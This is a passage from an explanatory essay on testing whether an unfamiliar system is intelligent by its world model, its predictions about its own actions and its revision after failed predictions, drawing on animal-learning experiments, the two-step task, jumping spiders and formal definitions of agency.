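# Recognising intelligence in an unfamiliar agent by its predictions and its learning from outcomes

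## What is the test, and what would make it workable?

People who study animals, build machines or search for life beyond Earth can all encounter something unfamiliar that seems to act with purpose. A commonly proposed test of whether such a thing is an intelligent agent looks at how it deals with its surroundings, regardless of its material or origin. To pass the test, the system must hold a model of its environment, use that model to predict what its own actions will do, and revise the model when the outcome differs from the prediction.

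A world model is information in a system that is enough to predict how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Revision, which some authors call updating, is a change in the world model caused by the difference between what the system predicted and what happened. A change with another cause, such as damage or a replacement part, does not count as revision.

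Navigation aids in a car show how a system can meet some of the conditions but not others. A road atlas meets the model condition because it contains enough information to work out where each turn leads, but it doesn't compute anything. An old satellite navigator with a fixed map also meets the prediction condition, since it computes an arrival time for each route it might recommend. If the council closes a bridge and the driver has to turn back, the navigator computes a new route from the car's new position. The next morning, however, it directs the driver to the same closed bridge, because the failed trip didn't change its stored map. A navigator that marked the bridge as closed after the failed crossing would meet the revision condition too. Revision requires both a model and a failed prediction, but a system can have a model without using it to predict, or make predictions without revising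 its model when they fail.

### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He described reasoning as a process with three steps. A person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, for instance by building a bridge to the finished design. Machines can go through the same steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor uses pulleys and levers to combine oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the water. For Craik, a model is something that shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, so the predictor is a model of the tide even though it looks nothing like one. An organism that carried a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions"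 could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose.

Craik offered this as a hypothesis about how thought works. In the test, we reason in the other direction, from the use of a model to the presence of a mind, and that step needs its own defence. Craik's examples show why, since he credited calculating machines, anti-aircraft predictors and the tide machine with the same ability to predict, though he thought the flexibility of mental prediction hard to imitate. The tide machine also has no influence on the tide. Craik remarked that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. That is a good reason to include a revision condition, but he wrote little in the chapter about how an organism would correct a faulty model.

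A few years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman applied a similar idea to rats. In 1946 he and his colleagues argued that a rat in a maze learns to expect food at a certain place, while rival theories held that it learns a chain of responses to stimuli. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* dates the term "cognitive map" to 1948. The difference between the theories matters when a familiar path is blocked, because a rat with a map may know another way round, while a rat that has learned only a chain of responses cannot use it past the block. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, reads Tolman's 1948 article as one side of a quarrel among behaviourists, and disputes the view, common among later writers, that it marked psychology's turn from behaviour to inner representations. Some critics of the concept argued in the 1990s that psychologists should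 stop assuming that mammals form cognitive maps.

Several theories have since made prediction central rather than treating it as one ability among many. Pain and Mann (2024) summarise predictive processing as the view that the brain tests hypotheses, using models of the world to predict its coming sensory input and updating them based on the error. Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) argue in *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction* that the ability to predict accurately approximates intelligence itself. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) put more weight on action, describing intelligent behaviour as adaptive control under uncertainty. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also includes action in his definition. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that intelligence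 is the ability to predict and influence the future. In an interview on the site of MIT's Poggio Lab, he described the purpose of a brain as predicting several futures, each depending on a possible action, and choosing the best one.

### Boundary, policy and goal

Before applying the test, an observer has to decide where the system ends, because this boundary fixes what counts as an input and what counts as an action. If the boundary encloses only the navigator, the inputs are satellite signals and a typed destination, and the actions are spoken directions. If it encloses the car with its driver, the actions are turns of the wheel. Engineers can usually take the boundary for granted. For example, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes an agent with a fixed embodiment, meaning a given set of possible observations and actions. An observer of an unfamiliar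 system is not given such a set.

The boundary also determines whether a revision counts as the agent's own. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed points out that an agent that has learned its own model can correct it by further learning, whereas a simulator made by engineers improves only when the engineers notice a mistake. With such a simulator, only an observer who put the engineers inside the boundary would see a system that revises its model.

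The remaining terms come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. At any moment the environment is in some state *s*. The system takes an action *a*, and the environment passes to a next state *s′*. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A world model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it, is any estimate P̂ of this function that stays within a fixed error ε:

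|P̂(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε

If turning left at a junction leads over the bridge with probability 0.99 and into a diversion with probability 0.01, a navigator's estimates of 0.95 and 0.05 are each within 0.04 of the true probability.

A system seldom receives the whole state as input. Instead, it has a history, which is the sequence of inputs and actions so far. A policy is the rule that gives the system's action for each history. In the simplest case, a goal is a set of states towards which the system steers. Richens and colleagues also allow goals that include ordered steps and alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

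A policy can exist without a world model, at least in principle, which is why model-free choice is distinguished from model-based choice. Suppose two commuters drive over the same bridge every day. One does so out of habit, because that road has always got her to work on time, and her choice is model-free. The other has compared the routes and predicted that the bridge is quickest, so her choice is model-based. Someone watching them drive past could not tell the difference. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, likens model-free and model-based systems to the fast, opaque, inflexible mind and the slow, transparent, flexible one in current theories of human thinking. People evidently use both, so the test cannot require a system to consult its model before every move.

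### Two meanings of "world model"

Authors use "world model" both for representations of an environment's current state and for models that predict how it will change. The dot marking a car's position on a navigation screen is a representation of the first kind, and on its own it doesn't show where the car will go. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the two uses "internal representation" and "future prediction". Richens and colleagues reserve the term for predictive models, while Zhu's broader definition covers an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The test requires a world model in the predictive sense, because an agent can't use the current state to predict what comes next without knowing how that state changes.

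A model can extrapolate what it receives, as when a video program continues a clip, or it can predict what would follow from different actions the system might take. The test requires the second kind of prediction. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines a measure of this difference called "agency gain". It compares the prediction errors of two models that are identical except that only one is given the system's action. If the errors are equal, knowing the action did not help predict what came next.

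People arguing about AI can easily mean different things by "prediction" and "learning". In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in effect that language models fail the test, because they predict what a person would say, whereas a world model would predict what will happen, and because nothing unexpected makes them change. Patel answered that a model working on a mathematics problem will notice that its approach is wrong and try another. Sutton meant lasting learning and Patel meant correction within one task, so both could be right. Sutton's claim about what the models predict is also open to dispute, since text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and Zhu thinks that learning to predict it may implicitly teach a system how the world responds.

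### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Intelligence is how well and how widely a system can achieve goals, including in situations new to it. This definition of intelligence is close to the one Poth and colleagues quote from Legg and Hutter, who turned theirs into a formal measure. Neither definition is generally accepted. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, finds little agreement on intelligence within or across the sciences that study it. Accounts of agency range from goal-directedness to a first-person perspective. The account in *Active Inference* also includes an observer's ability to explain a system's actions by its mental states. This resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

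The definition of agency affects what the test can prove. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) ties agency to representing alternative actions and comparing their outcomes. On that view, every agent has a model and makes predictions by definition, so the test cannot discover that agents need models. If agency is defined by what a system achieves, whether agents need models remains an open question.

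*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) separates agency from intelligence roughly where the test moves from prediction to revision. It defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions. An intelligent system must also learn from interaction, monitor whether that learning still works, and change what it observes or does when it does not. The paper's formal conditions for agency include choice and effect. Choice means that the system's internal state *S* does not fully determine its action *A*, H(*A* | *S*) > 0, where H measures uncertainty. Effect means that the action carries information about the next state *S′* beyond what *S* already gives, MI(*A*; *S′* | *S*) > 0. Awkwardly, a program that always makes the same move from the same internal state would fail the choice condition, because H(*A* | *S*) = 0, and so would not count as an agent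 however well it played.

The test does not show whether a system is conscious. A system might steer towards goals across many environments without there being anything it is like to be that system. Predictive processing does figure in some theories of consciousness, including that of the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's view that consciousness depends on biology but considers the reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn".

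### Three demands on a workable test

A workable test would set conditions that are necessary and sufficient for intelligence, meaning that every intelligent agent meets them and nothing else does. An intelligent system that failed would be a false negative, and an unintelligent system that passed would be a false positive. An observer would also be able to check the conditions without knowing the system's goals.

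How strictly a test must meet the first two demands depends on what the definition is for. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact concept replacing a loose everyday one can be more or less satisfactory, but never simply right or wrong. Zoologists narrowed the word "fish" to exclude whales, and the gain for science justified the departure from ordinary speech. A test of intelligence could likewise be acceptable if it gave a few surprising results in borderline cases, but not if it excluded most of what people call intelligent or included a great deal that nobody does.

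Chen argues against defining intelligence as prediction alone because weather and earthquake forecasting systems would then qualify. The test excludes these systems because they do not predict the effects of their own actions. Chen's other example is a harder problem for the test. Two people foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A definition based only on prediction must rate them equally intelligent, because their predictions are equally good. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. The test has no such requirement, so it could pass a system that chooses badly even though it perfectly predicts the results of its actions.

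An observer can't conclude that someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella failed to predict the rain, because that person may enjoy getting wet. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into prediction and steering and observes that only prediction has an objective score. That score depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened, regardless of what the forecaster wants. Skill at steering has to be judged against a goal. A pineapple pizza, for example, is a success only if the person eating it likes pineapple. Even the objective score requires a stated prediction, which an unfamiliar creature does not provide.

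Richens and colleagues describe how a policy, a goal and a world model are related. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what an agent wants, derives the goal from the policy and a model. Their own method recovers the model from the policy and the goal. Each method needs two of the three, but an observer of an unknown system has at most part of the policy, the actions it happened to take while someone was watching. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes a further risk of circularity in looking only at behaviour. If outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, it becomes the criterion, and a good mimic counts as an agent.

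Three systems are useful for trying out these demands. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. Some newer thermostats also record how long the room takes to warm up and start the boiler earlier on cold mornings.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no nervous system. It creeps over damp surfaces as a network of tubes. When it touches food in two places, the tubes connecting the two places thicken and many of the others wither.

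A chess program such as Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, then plays the move that leads to the best-rated position. It uses the same rules and the same method of rating positions in the next game, whether it won or lost the last one.

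## Can behaviour show that a system predicts what its actions will do?

Suppose the two commuters who drive over the same bridge, one out of habit and one because she has compared the routes, both hear that their office has moved across town. The one who predicts can take a new road the next morning. A driver ruled entirely by habit would keep heading for the bridge until enough wasted journeys had weakened the habit. Experiments on prediction recreate this situation by training a subject to do something, then changing either the value of the result or what the action causes. The most informative choices are those the subject makes before it has experienced the action with its new result, because a system that only repeats previously rewarded actions would not yet behave differently.

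### Changing what a result is worth

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran an early experiment of this kind in 1930. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes three groups of rats that ran a maze over 17 days. Rats that found food in the goal box every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found any improved only a little. The third group found no food until day 11, then found it every day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well on day 12 as those that had found food from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward but had not used this knowledge until there was food to reach, which psychologists call latent learning.

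The result is hard to explain if rats learn only by strengthening turns that lead to food, because a single meal on day 11 would have strengthened that day's wrong turns along with the right ones. However, even the rats that never found food improved slightly, so something else, such as leaving the maze at the goal box, may have rewarded them a little. The experiment is also better evidence that the rats had stored a layout of the maze than that they used it to predict where each turn would lead.

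Outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward unappealing after training, comes closer to testing prediction. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the lever's food and the others an aversion to the free food. In the final test, the lever produced no food. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

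A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because every rat had acquired an aversion and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not have discovered by pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad.

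Adams reported in 1982 that the effect disappeared with longer practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. The usual interpretation is that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. The training schedule matters too, since an action tends to stay sensitive to devaluation when more presses reliably bring more food. So the same animal can pass or fail with the same lever, depending on its training. A failure is evidence about what controls one action at one time, and doesn't show that the animal can't predict.

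A rat can also fail because it doesn't yet know that it no longer wants the food. In the standard procedure, the rat eats the food and the experimenter then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only if the rat had tasted the food again before the test. Without that second taste, the rat had apparently not found out that it disliked the food, however well it knew what the lever did. Another laboratory found an effect without the extra tasting, and Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's position in the sequence explained the difference.

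Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar water, either pulling a chain then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Half received the injection immediately after drinking and half six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and had no effect on the final one. They infer that a Pavlovian process, meaning a learned reaction to signals of food, controls actions close to the reward, while actions further away depend on how good the food was when the animal last tried it. If so, a drop in the action nearest the food may not involve any prediction of what that action will do.

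### Changing what an action causes

The experimenter can instead leave the reward as it is and weaken the connection between the action and the reward, a procedure called contingency degradation. Psychologists often measure the connection as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

If a press brings water with probability 0.05 and waiting brings none, ΔP is 0.05. If water also arrives with probability 0.05 when the rat doesn't press, ΔP is zero. Water still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes it more likely. When L. J. Hammond made a change of this kind in 1980, the rats pressed less.

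Free water might reduce pressing because the rats are less thirsty or spend more time at the spout. To test for this, later experimenters trained rats on two actions with different rewards, then gave them only one of the rewards for free. The rats reduced the action that had earned that reward more than the other action, which a general loss of interest wouldn't explain.

Contingency degradation is weaker evidence of prediction than devaluation. The rats experience the new arrangement, often over many sessions, so a model-free learner can also adjust to it. Each free drink rewards whatever the rat was doing instead of pressing, which makes those alternatives more attractive. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to see pressing decline before the rat had spent much time waiting and drinking. Experiments on learning from error, by contrast, let the subject experience the new result.

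Dickinson, working with Balleine and others, used the two procedures to define goal-directed action. An action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because it knows that the action causes a certain result and currently desires that result. Contingency degradation tests the knowledge, and devaluation tests the desire. These criteria also require the prediction to guide what the animal does, which the test does not, as Chen's umbrella example showed. The drawback is that the experimenter must already know what the animal wants in order to devalue it.

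### The two-step task

An aversion to food is hard to undo, so devaluation gives roughly one measurement per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a game that poses a similar problem on every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. A round began with a choice between two Tibetan characters. Each character had its own coloured screen, which it led to 70% of the time, and it led to the other character's screen 30% of the time. There the player chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. The 70% figure stayed fixed, but the chances of winning drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

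Call the characters A and B, and suppose that A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one. A model-based player works out the value Q of each character by averaging over the screens it might lead to, where V is the estimated chance of winning with the better option on a screen:

Q(A) = 0.7 × V(pink) + 0.3 × V(blue)

Q(B) = 0.3 × V(pink) + 0.7 × V(blue)

If the player values pink at 0.4 and blue at 0.3, A is worth 0.37 and B is worth 0.33, so she picks A. This time A happens to lead to the blue screen, and she wins. If the win raises her estimate for blue to 0.8, A is now worth 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52 and B is worth 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68. She switches to B because it is more likely to lead back to blue, even though A has just ended in a win. A model-free player keeps a single running score for each character. The win raises the score for A, so he chooses A again.

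| What followed the choice of A | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Other screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to switch to B |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Other screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-based and model-free strategies. Players tended to repeat a choice that had ended in a win, whichever screen it had led to, and a model-based strategy alone would not produce this. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, which a simple model-free strategy would not produce. In individual estimates, 14 of the 17 players showed the general tendency to repeat winning choices, 10 showed the model-based pattern, and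 7 showed both. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each player's choices, the median weight on the model-based values was 39%.

A player who shows no model-based pattern may see no point in planning. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* indicate that planning does not improve performance in the original game, because the chances of winning change too little and the route to each screen is too uncertain. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* therefore includes data from a newer version in which planning helps more.

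### Habits that imitate planning

A positive result is also open to question. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones under certain conditions. The simple model-free player above records only which character he chose and whether he won. With a fuller description of his situation, including the screen on which he last won, he can learn a separate habit for each case. After a win on blue, choosing B tends to win again, since blue usually stays good for a while and B usually leads there. Practice alone can teach him "after blue wins, choose B". When A unexpectedly leads to blue and he wins, he switches to B, as a planner would, without working out where B leads.

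Changes to the game can mislead an experimenter even without such habits. Akam and colleagues found that apparently harmless modifications can create correlations that make a model-free strategy look like planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* points out that the pattern each strategy should produce depends on how that version of the game is structured. An experimenter who changes the rewards or the transitions therefore can't assume that the table for the original game still applies.

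One remedy is to change the transitions during the game. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the character that usually led to one screen occasionally starts leading to the other. After a reversal, the rule "after blue wins, choose B" usually sends the player to pink. A planner who has noticed the reversal can combine the new transitions with her current beliefs about the screens, while a player relying on the sophisticated habit has to unlearn it.

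The experiment in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a signal to announce the reversals. The player doesn't have to detect them, but a habit learner can use the signal as another feature. He could learn one response to a win on blue under one signal and a different response under the other. With two screens and two signals, he needs only four habits, and he could learn them all with enough practice. With ten two-valued features, he would need up to 1,024. An experimenter can therefore make imitation less plausible by testing combinations the subject has never met, although no finite series of trials rules out every possible set of stored responses.

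A chooser can also fall between the two strategies by storing a successor representation. This is a summary of the states that each action has tended to lead to over the longer run. If M(*a*, *s*) is the expected number of future visits to state *s* after action *a*, usually with less weight on distant visits, and R(*s*) is the reward in that state, the value of the action is

Q(*a*) = Σ M(*a*, *s*) × R(*s*)

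The sum runs over all the states. In the two-step task, M contains the same 0.7 and 0.3 as the model, so this chooser also gets 0.52 and 0.68 and switches to B. It can also explain latent learning, because a rat could build up M while wandering through an empty maze and insert the value of the food on day 11.

The difference appears when a connection changes further along a route. Suppose one driver knows that a left turn leads to the bridge and that the bridge leads to the market. When she hears that the bridge has closed, she can work out at once that turning left won't get her to the market. A second driver, who has stored only that turning left usually ends at the market, has to make the failed trip before he learns this. Both would stop turning left as soon as they heard that the market had closed. Reversals in the two-step task do not distinguish these drivers, because the task has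 only one uncertain step and both must relearn it from the same experience.

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues used longer sequences to separate them. People learned two sequences of states that ended in different rewards. Later, they started partway along, found that the endings had been swapped, and then had to choose between the two original starting points. In other trials, the rewards changed but the connections between states stayed the same. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed connections, as they would if they relied partly on stored summaries. Such a summary satisfies the test's prediction condition only to a degree. It predicts where an action will lead, but the prediction holds only as long as the rest of the route and the system's later choices stay the same.

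### A problem met only once

Learned habits need practice, so an experimenter can exclude them by giving each animal a new problem and a single attempt. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, did this with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often take a roundabout path to reach them. They placed laboratory-reared spiders on a platform from which they could see a lure, a dead spider, hanging at the end of one of two raised routes. After climbing down, a spider could no longer see the lure and had to choose between the two poles where the routes began. In some layouts, it had to walk away from the lure or past the wrong pole to reach the correct one.

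Tarsitano and Jackson used 12 arrangements of the routes and the lure, which they analysed as six pairs. In five pairs, the position of the lure significantly affected the spiders' choices. In the sixth, too few spiders chose a pole for a clear answer. Many spiders chose neither pole, especially in some layouts, so the success rates apply only to those that attempted a route. Of the spiders that chose wrongly, almost half gave up at the top of the first pole. They could not see the lure from there on either route, and Tarsitano and Jackson did not know why they stopped.

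Later experiments used water, which *Portia* avoids, to prevent shortcuts. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which the experimenters removed the lures once the spider had left its viewing tower. In that study, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a significant preference for the correct route in each of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider, and treats it as evidence that the animals can hold a plan in working memory.

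A spider might do well in these experiments by following any path that ends at prey. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) reports an experiment in which each spider had a long walkway and some also had a direct causeway. When the causeway was there, 49 of 60 spiders went towards it. When it was missing, 38 of 60 went to the long walkway. None of 49 spiders that saw pieces of leaf instead of prey took the walkway. The preference is clear but far from perfect, since the other 22 spiders without a causeway went to the water's edge. Only 12 of the 38 that chose the walkway completed it under the experimenters' rules.

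These spiders had no chance to learn the solution by trial and error, but natural selection might have given them a simple rule for finding it. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for such a rule by comparing routes that differed in whether they led towards or away from the lure, ran clockwise or anticlockwise, or passed the wrong pole. They found no pattern that suggested one. Cross and Jackson also argue that the accumulated evidence does not fit the idea that *Portia* solves detours by simple rules.

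Their comparisons don't exclude every rule. A spider could look at the prey, trace the connected supports back with its eyes, and walk to where the tracing ended. This rule would work for every layout, so it wouldn't produce a preference for one kind of route. It arguably also counts as planning, since it uses the layout to find which starting point leads to the prey. A more revealing experiment would change what a path does without changing how it looks, for instance by making the spider slide backwards on it, then test whether the spider takes this into account when it chooses among new routes.

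### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as a designed plug, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Watching a system succeed is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent, because the definition depends on what the system would do in other circumstances.

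Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left the chance is 0.30. Now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, with probability 0.9, and heading left becomes the better choice. Alternatively, leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time. Heading left is again better, because it usually carries the mouse to the right. A mouse that adapts to both changes meets the definition.

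Kenton and colleagues represent each part of this situation with two variables. One records what happens on a given occasion, such as where the mouse ends up, and the other records the rule that governs it, such as the probability of slipping. They change one rule at a time and check whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes in response. This procedure can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Changing the ice tests what the mouse knows about its actions, and changing the cheese tests what it wants, so the two tests correspond closely to Dickinson's criteria.

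The procedure provably finds the right agents and goals under strong assumptions. The agent must be able to learn about every change and choose optimally after it. The experimenter must be able to make one variable depend on another in any way the procedure requires. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the position as the goal. This definition therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary, just as the test does.

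Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about the new ice by slipping on it many times, and suggest measuring its rule after its learning has settled. A model-free learner that is still learning would eventually adapt, so it would count as an agent. Their definition therefore identifies systems that direct their influence towards some result, but doesn't show that they predict the result before acting.

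### When training or evolution does the adapting

The same question arises when something outside the system does the adapting. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. A policy that no longer learns will usually behave as before when its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy.

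The example of a content recommender shows why someone might want to include the process that creates a system. Suppose engineers train a recommender to maximise clicks, as predicted from past users' behaviour. If the recommendations affected users' opinions differently, the data would change and the next version would recommend different things. On this account, the recommender and the process that creates it together influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although no single version of the software adjusts to those opinions.

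Including the creation process makes the definition very broad when applied to living things. Natural selection would have produced a different *Portia* if walkways had behaved differently over millions of years, but the same is true of a plant that turns towards light. Cross and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's terms to argue that *Portia* is a Popperian creature, one that tries out solutions internally before acting. Darwinian creatures inherit their solutions from natural selection, and Skinnerian creatures find them by trial and error during their own lives. All these creatures, considered together with whatever shaped them, would have behaved differently in a different world, but only Popperian creatures can adjust to a change before they or their ancestors have suffered from it.

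The chess program is an easy case because its history is known. If someone gives it a new rule for how the knight moves, it will search with that rule in its next game, without practice. If the board behaves differently and nobody changes the program's rules, the program will keep making the same mistakes. A thermostat that records warming times can adjust to a weaker boiler after a few cold mornings, but it could not adjust to a cooling unit. Before treating an unfamiliar system's quick adjustment as evidence of prediction, an observer would have to know which situations the system or its predecessors had already met.

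Training can also produce a system that adapts after training has ended. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that they had trained a neural network on the two-step task with a model-free method. They then fixed the strengths of its connections, so it could carry information from one round to the next only in its internal activity. The network still produced the model-based pattern of choices. Training might have given it something that works like a model of the transitions, or the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues described. If the transitions never change, its choices are compatible with both.

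## Can behaviour show that a system revises its model?

To test whether a subject revises its model, experimenters must let it act, wait for a prediction to fail and look for a change in what it does next. Changes in behaviour are easy to find, but many have nothing to do with a mistaken prediction. For example, a tired runner slows down, people stop noticing the ticking of a kitchen clock, and a thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm.

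### Five kinds of change

The table lists five kinds of change that an observer might confuse, beginning with the one that requires the least of the system. The last column gives an experiment that distinguishes each kind from the one below it.

| Kind of change | Cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The system has used up or damaged something it needs to respond | Apply a stronger stimulus. A habituated system responds, and an exhausted one doesn't |
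| Habituation | The same stimulus keeps recurring | Continue the disturbance whatever the system does. Habituation makes the response fade, while fixed feedback keeps it going |
| Fixed feedback | The present state differs from a set target | Give a harmless signal before each disturbance, then the signal alone. Only a system that forms associations comes to respond to it |
| Association | Two events have occurred together | Let one prediction fail, then offer a different choice that depends on the same fact. Only a system with a corrected model chooses differently without practice |
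| Correction of a model | The outcome differs from the prediction | |

*Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism, illustrates the first two experiments. It anchors itself to a surface, filters food from the water and contracts into a ball when something jolts it. If mild jolts keep coming, it contracts less and less often. A strong jolt still makes it contract at full speed, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the change. Its response fades even though contracting does nothing to stop the jolts, whereas a thermostat in a room with an open window would keep the heating on all day.

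*Stentor* could habituate to taps through a mechanism much simpler than learning that they are harmless. For example, a store could fill a little with each tap, weaken the response as it fills, and slowly drain. After a few hours' rest, *Stentor* habituates to a second series of taps faster than it did to the first, which suggests a second store that drains more slowly. Neither store has to contain any information about what follows a tap. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, and *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) models habituation in the slime mould *Physarum*.

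The experiment on association needs a control group, because shocks alone can make an animal startle at anything, including the signal. A second group should therefore receive the same signals and shocks at separate times. This group may learn that the signal means no shock is coming, so some experimenters prefer to time the shocks at random, which makes the signal useless for predicting them.

One failure affects more decisions when a system corrects its model than when it only weakens an association. Suppose a driver finds the bridge closed on her way to the market, and her usual route to the railway station also crosses it. If the failure has only weakened her habit of taking that road to the market, she may still head for the bridge when she next goes to the station. If she has corrected her map, she will avoid the bridge on that trip too.

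### Learning from prediction error

Revision, as the test defines it, also requires that a failed prediction caused the change. The best-known behavioural evidence for such a cause comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly meets a signal, such as a tone, shortly before something important, such as food or a shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed that the strength *V* of the animal's association changes on each trial by a fixed fraction of the prediction error:

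Δ*V* = α × (λ − *V*total)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and *V*total is the combined strength of all signals present. The fraction α depends on the signal and the outcome. Braun (2020) writes the error in *Lecture 9* as δ = *r* − *v*, the reward received minus the reward expected.

Suppose α is 0.3 and λ is 1, and a tone comes before a shock for the first time. The animal does not yet expect a shock, so the error is 1 and the strength rises to 0.30. On the second trial the error is 0.70, and the strength rises to 0.51. On the third trial the error is 0.49, and the strength rises to 0.66. The gains shrink as the shock becomes less surprising. If the tone then sounds without a shock, λ is zero, the error is −0.66, and the strength falls to 0.46.

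A learning curve of this shape doesn't prove that errors drive the learning. A system that strengthened the association with every pairing, but more slowly as it approached a ceiling, would produce the same curve. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Leon Kamin presented a way to distinguish the two explanations. One group of rats first learned that a noise came before a shock. Then this group and a control group received the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. Finally, he presented the light alone and measured how much it reduced the rats' lever pressing.

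The control group feared the light, but the rats that had already learned about the noise reacted to it only weakly. The light had come before the shock equally often for both groups, so pairing alone can't explain the difference. The second group's earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

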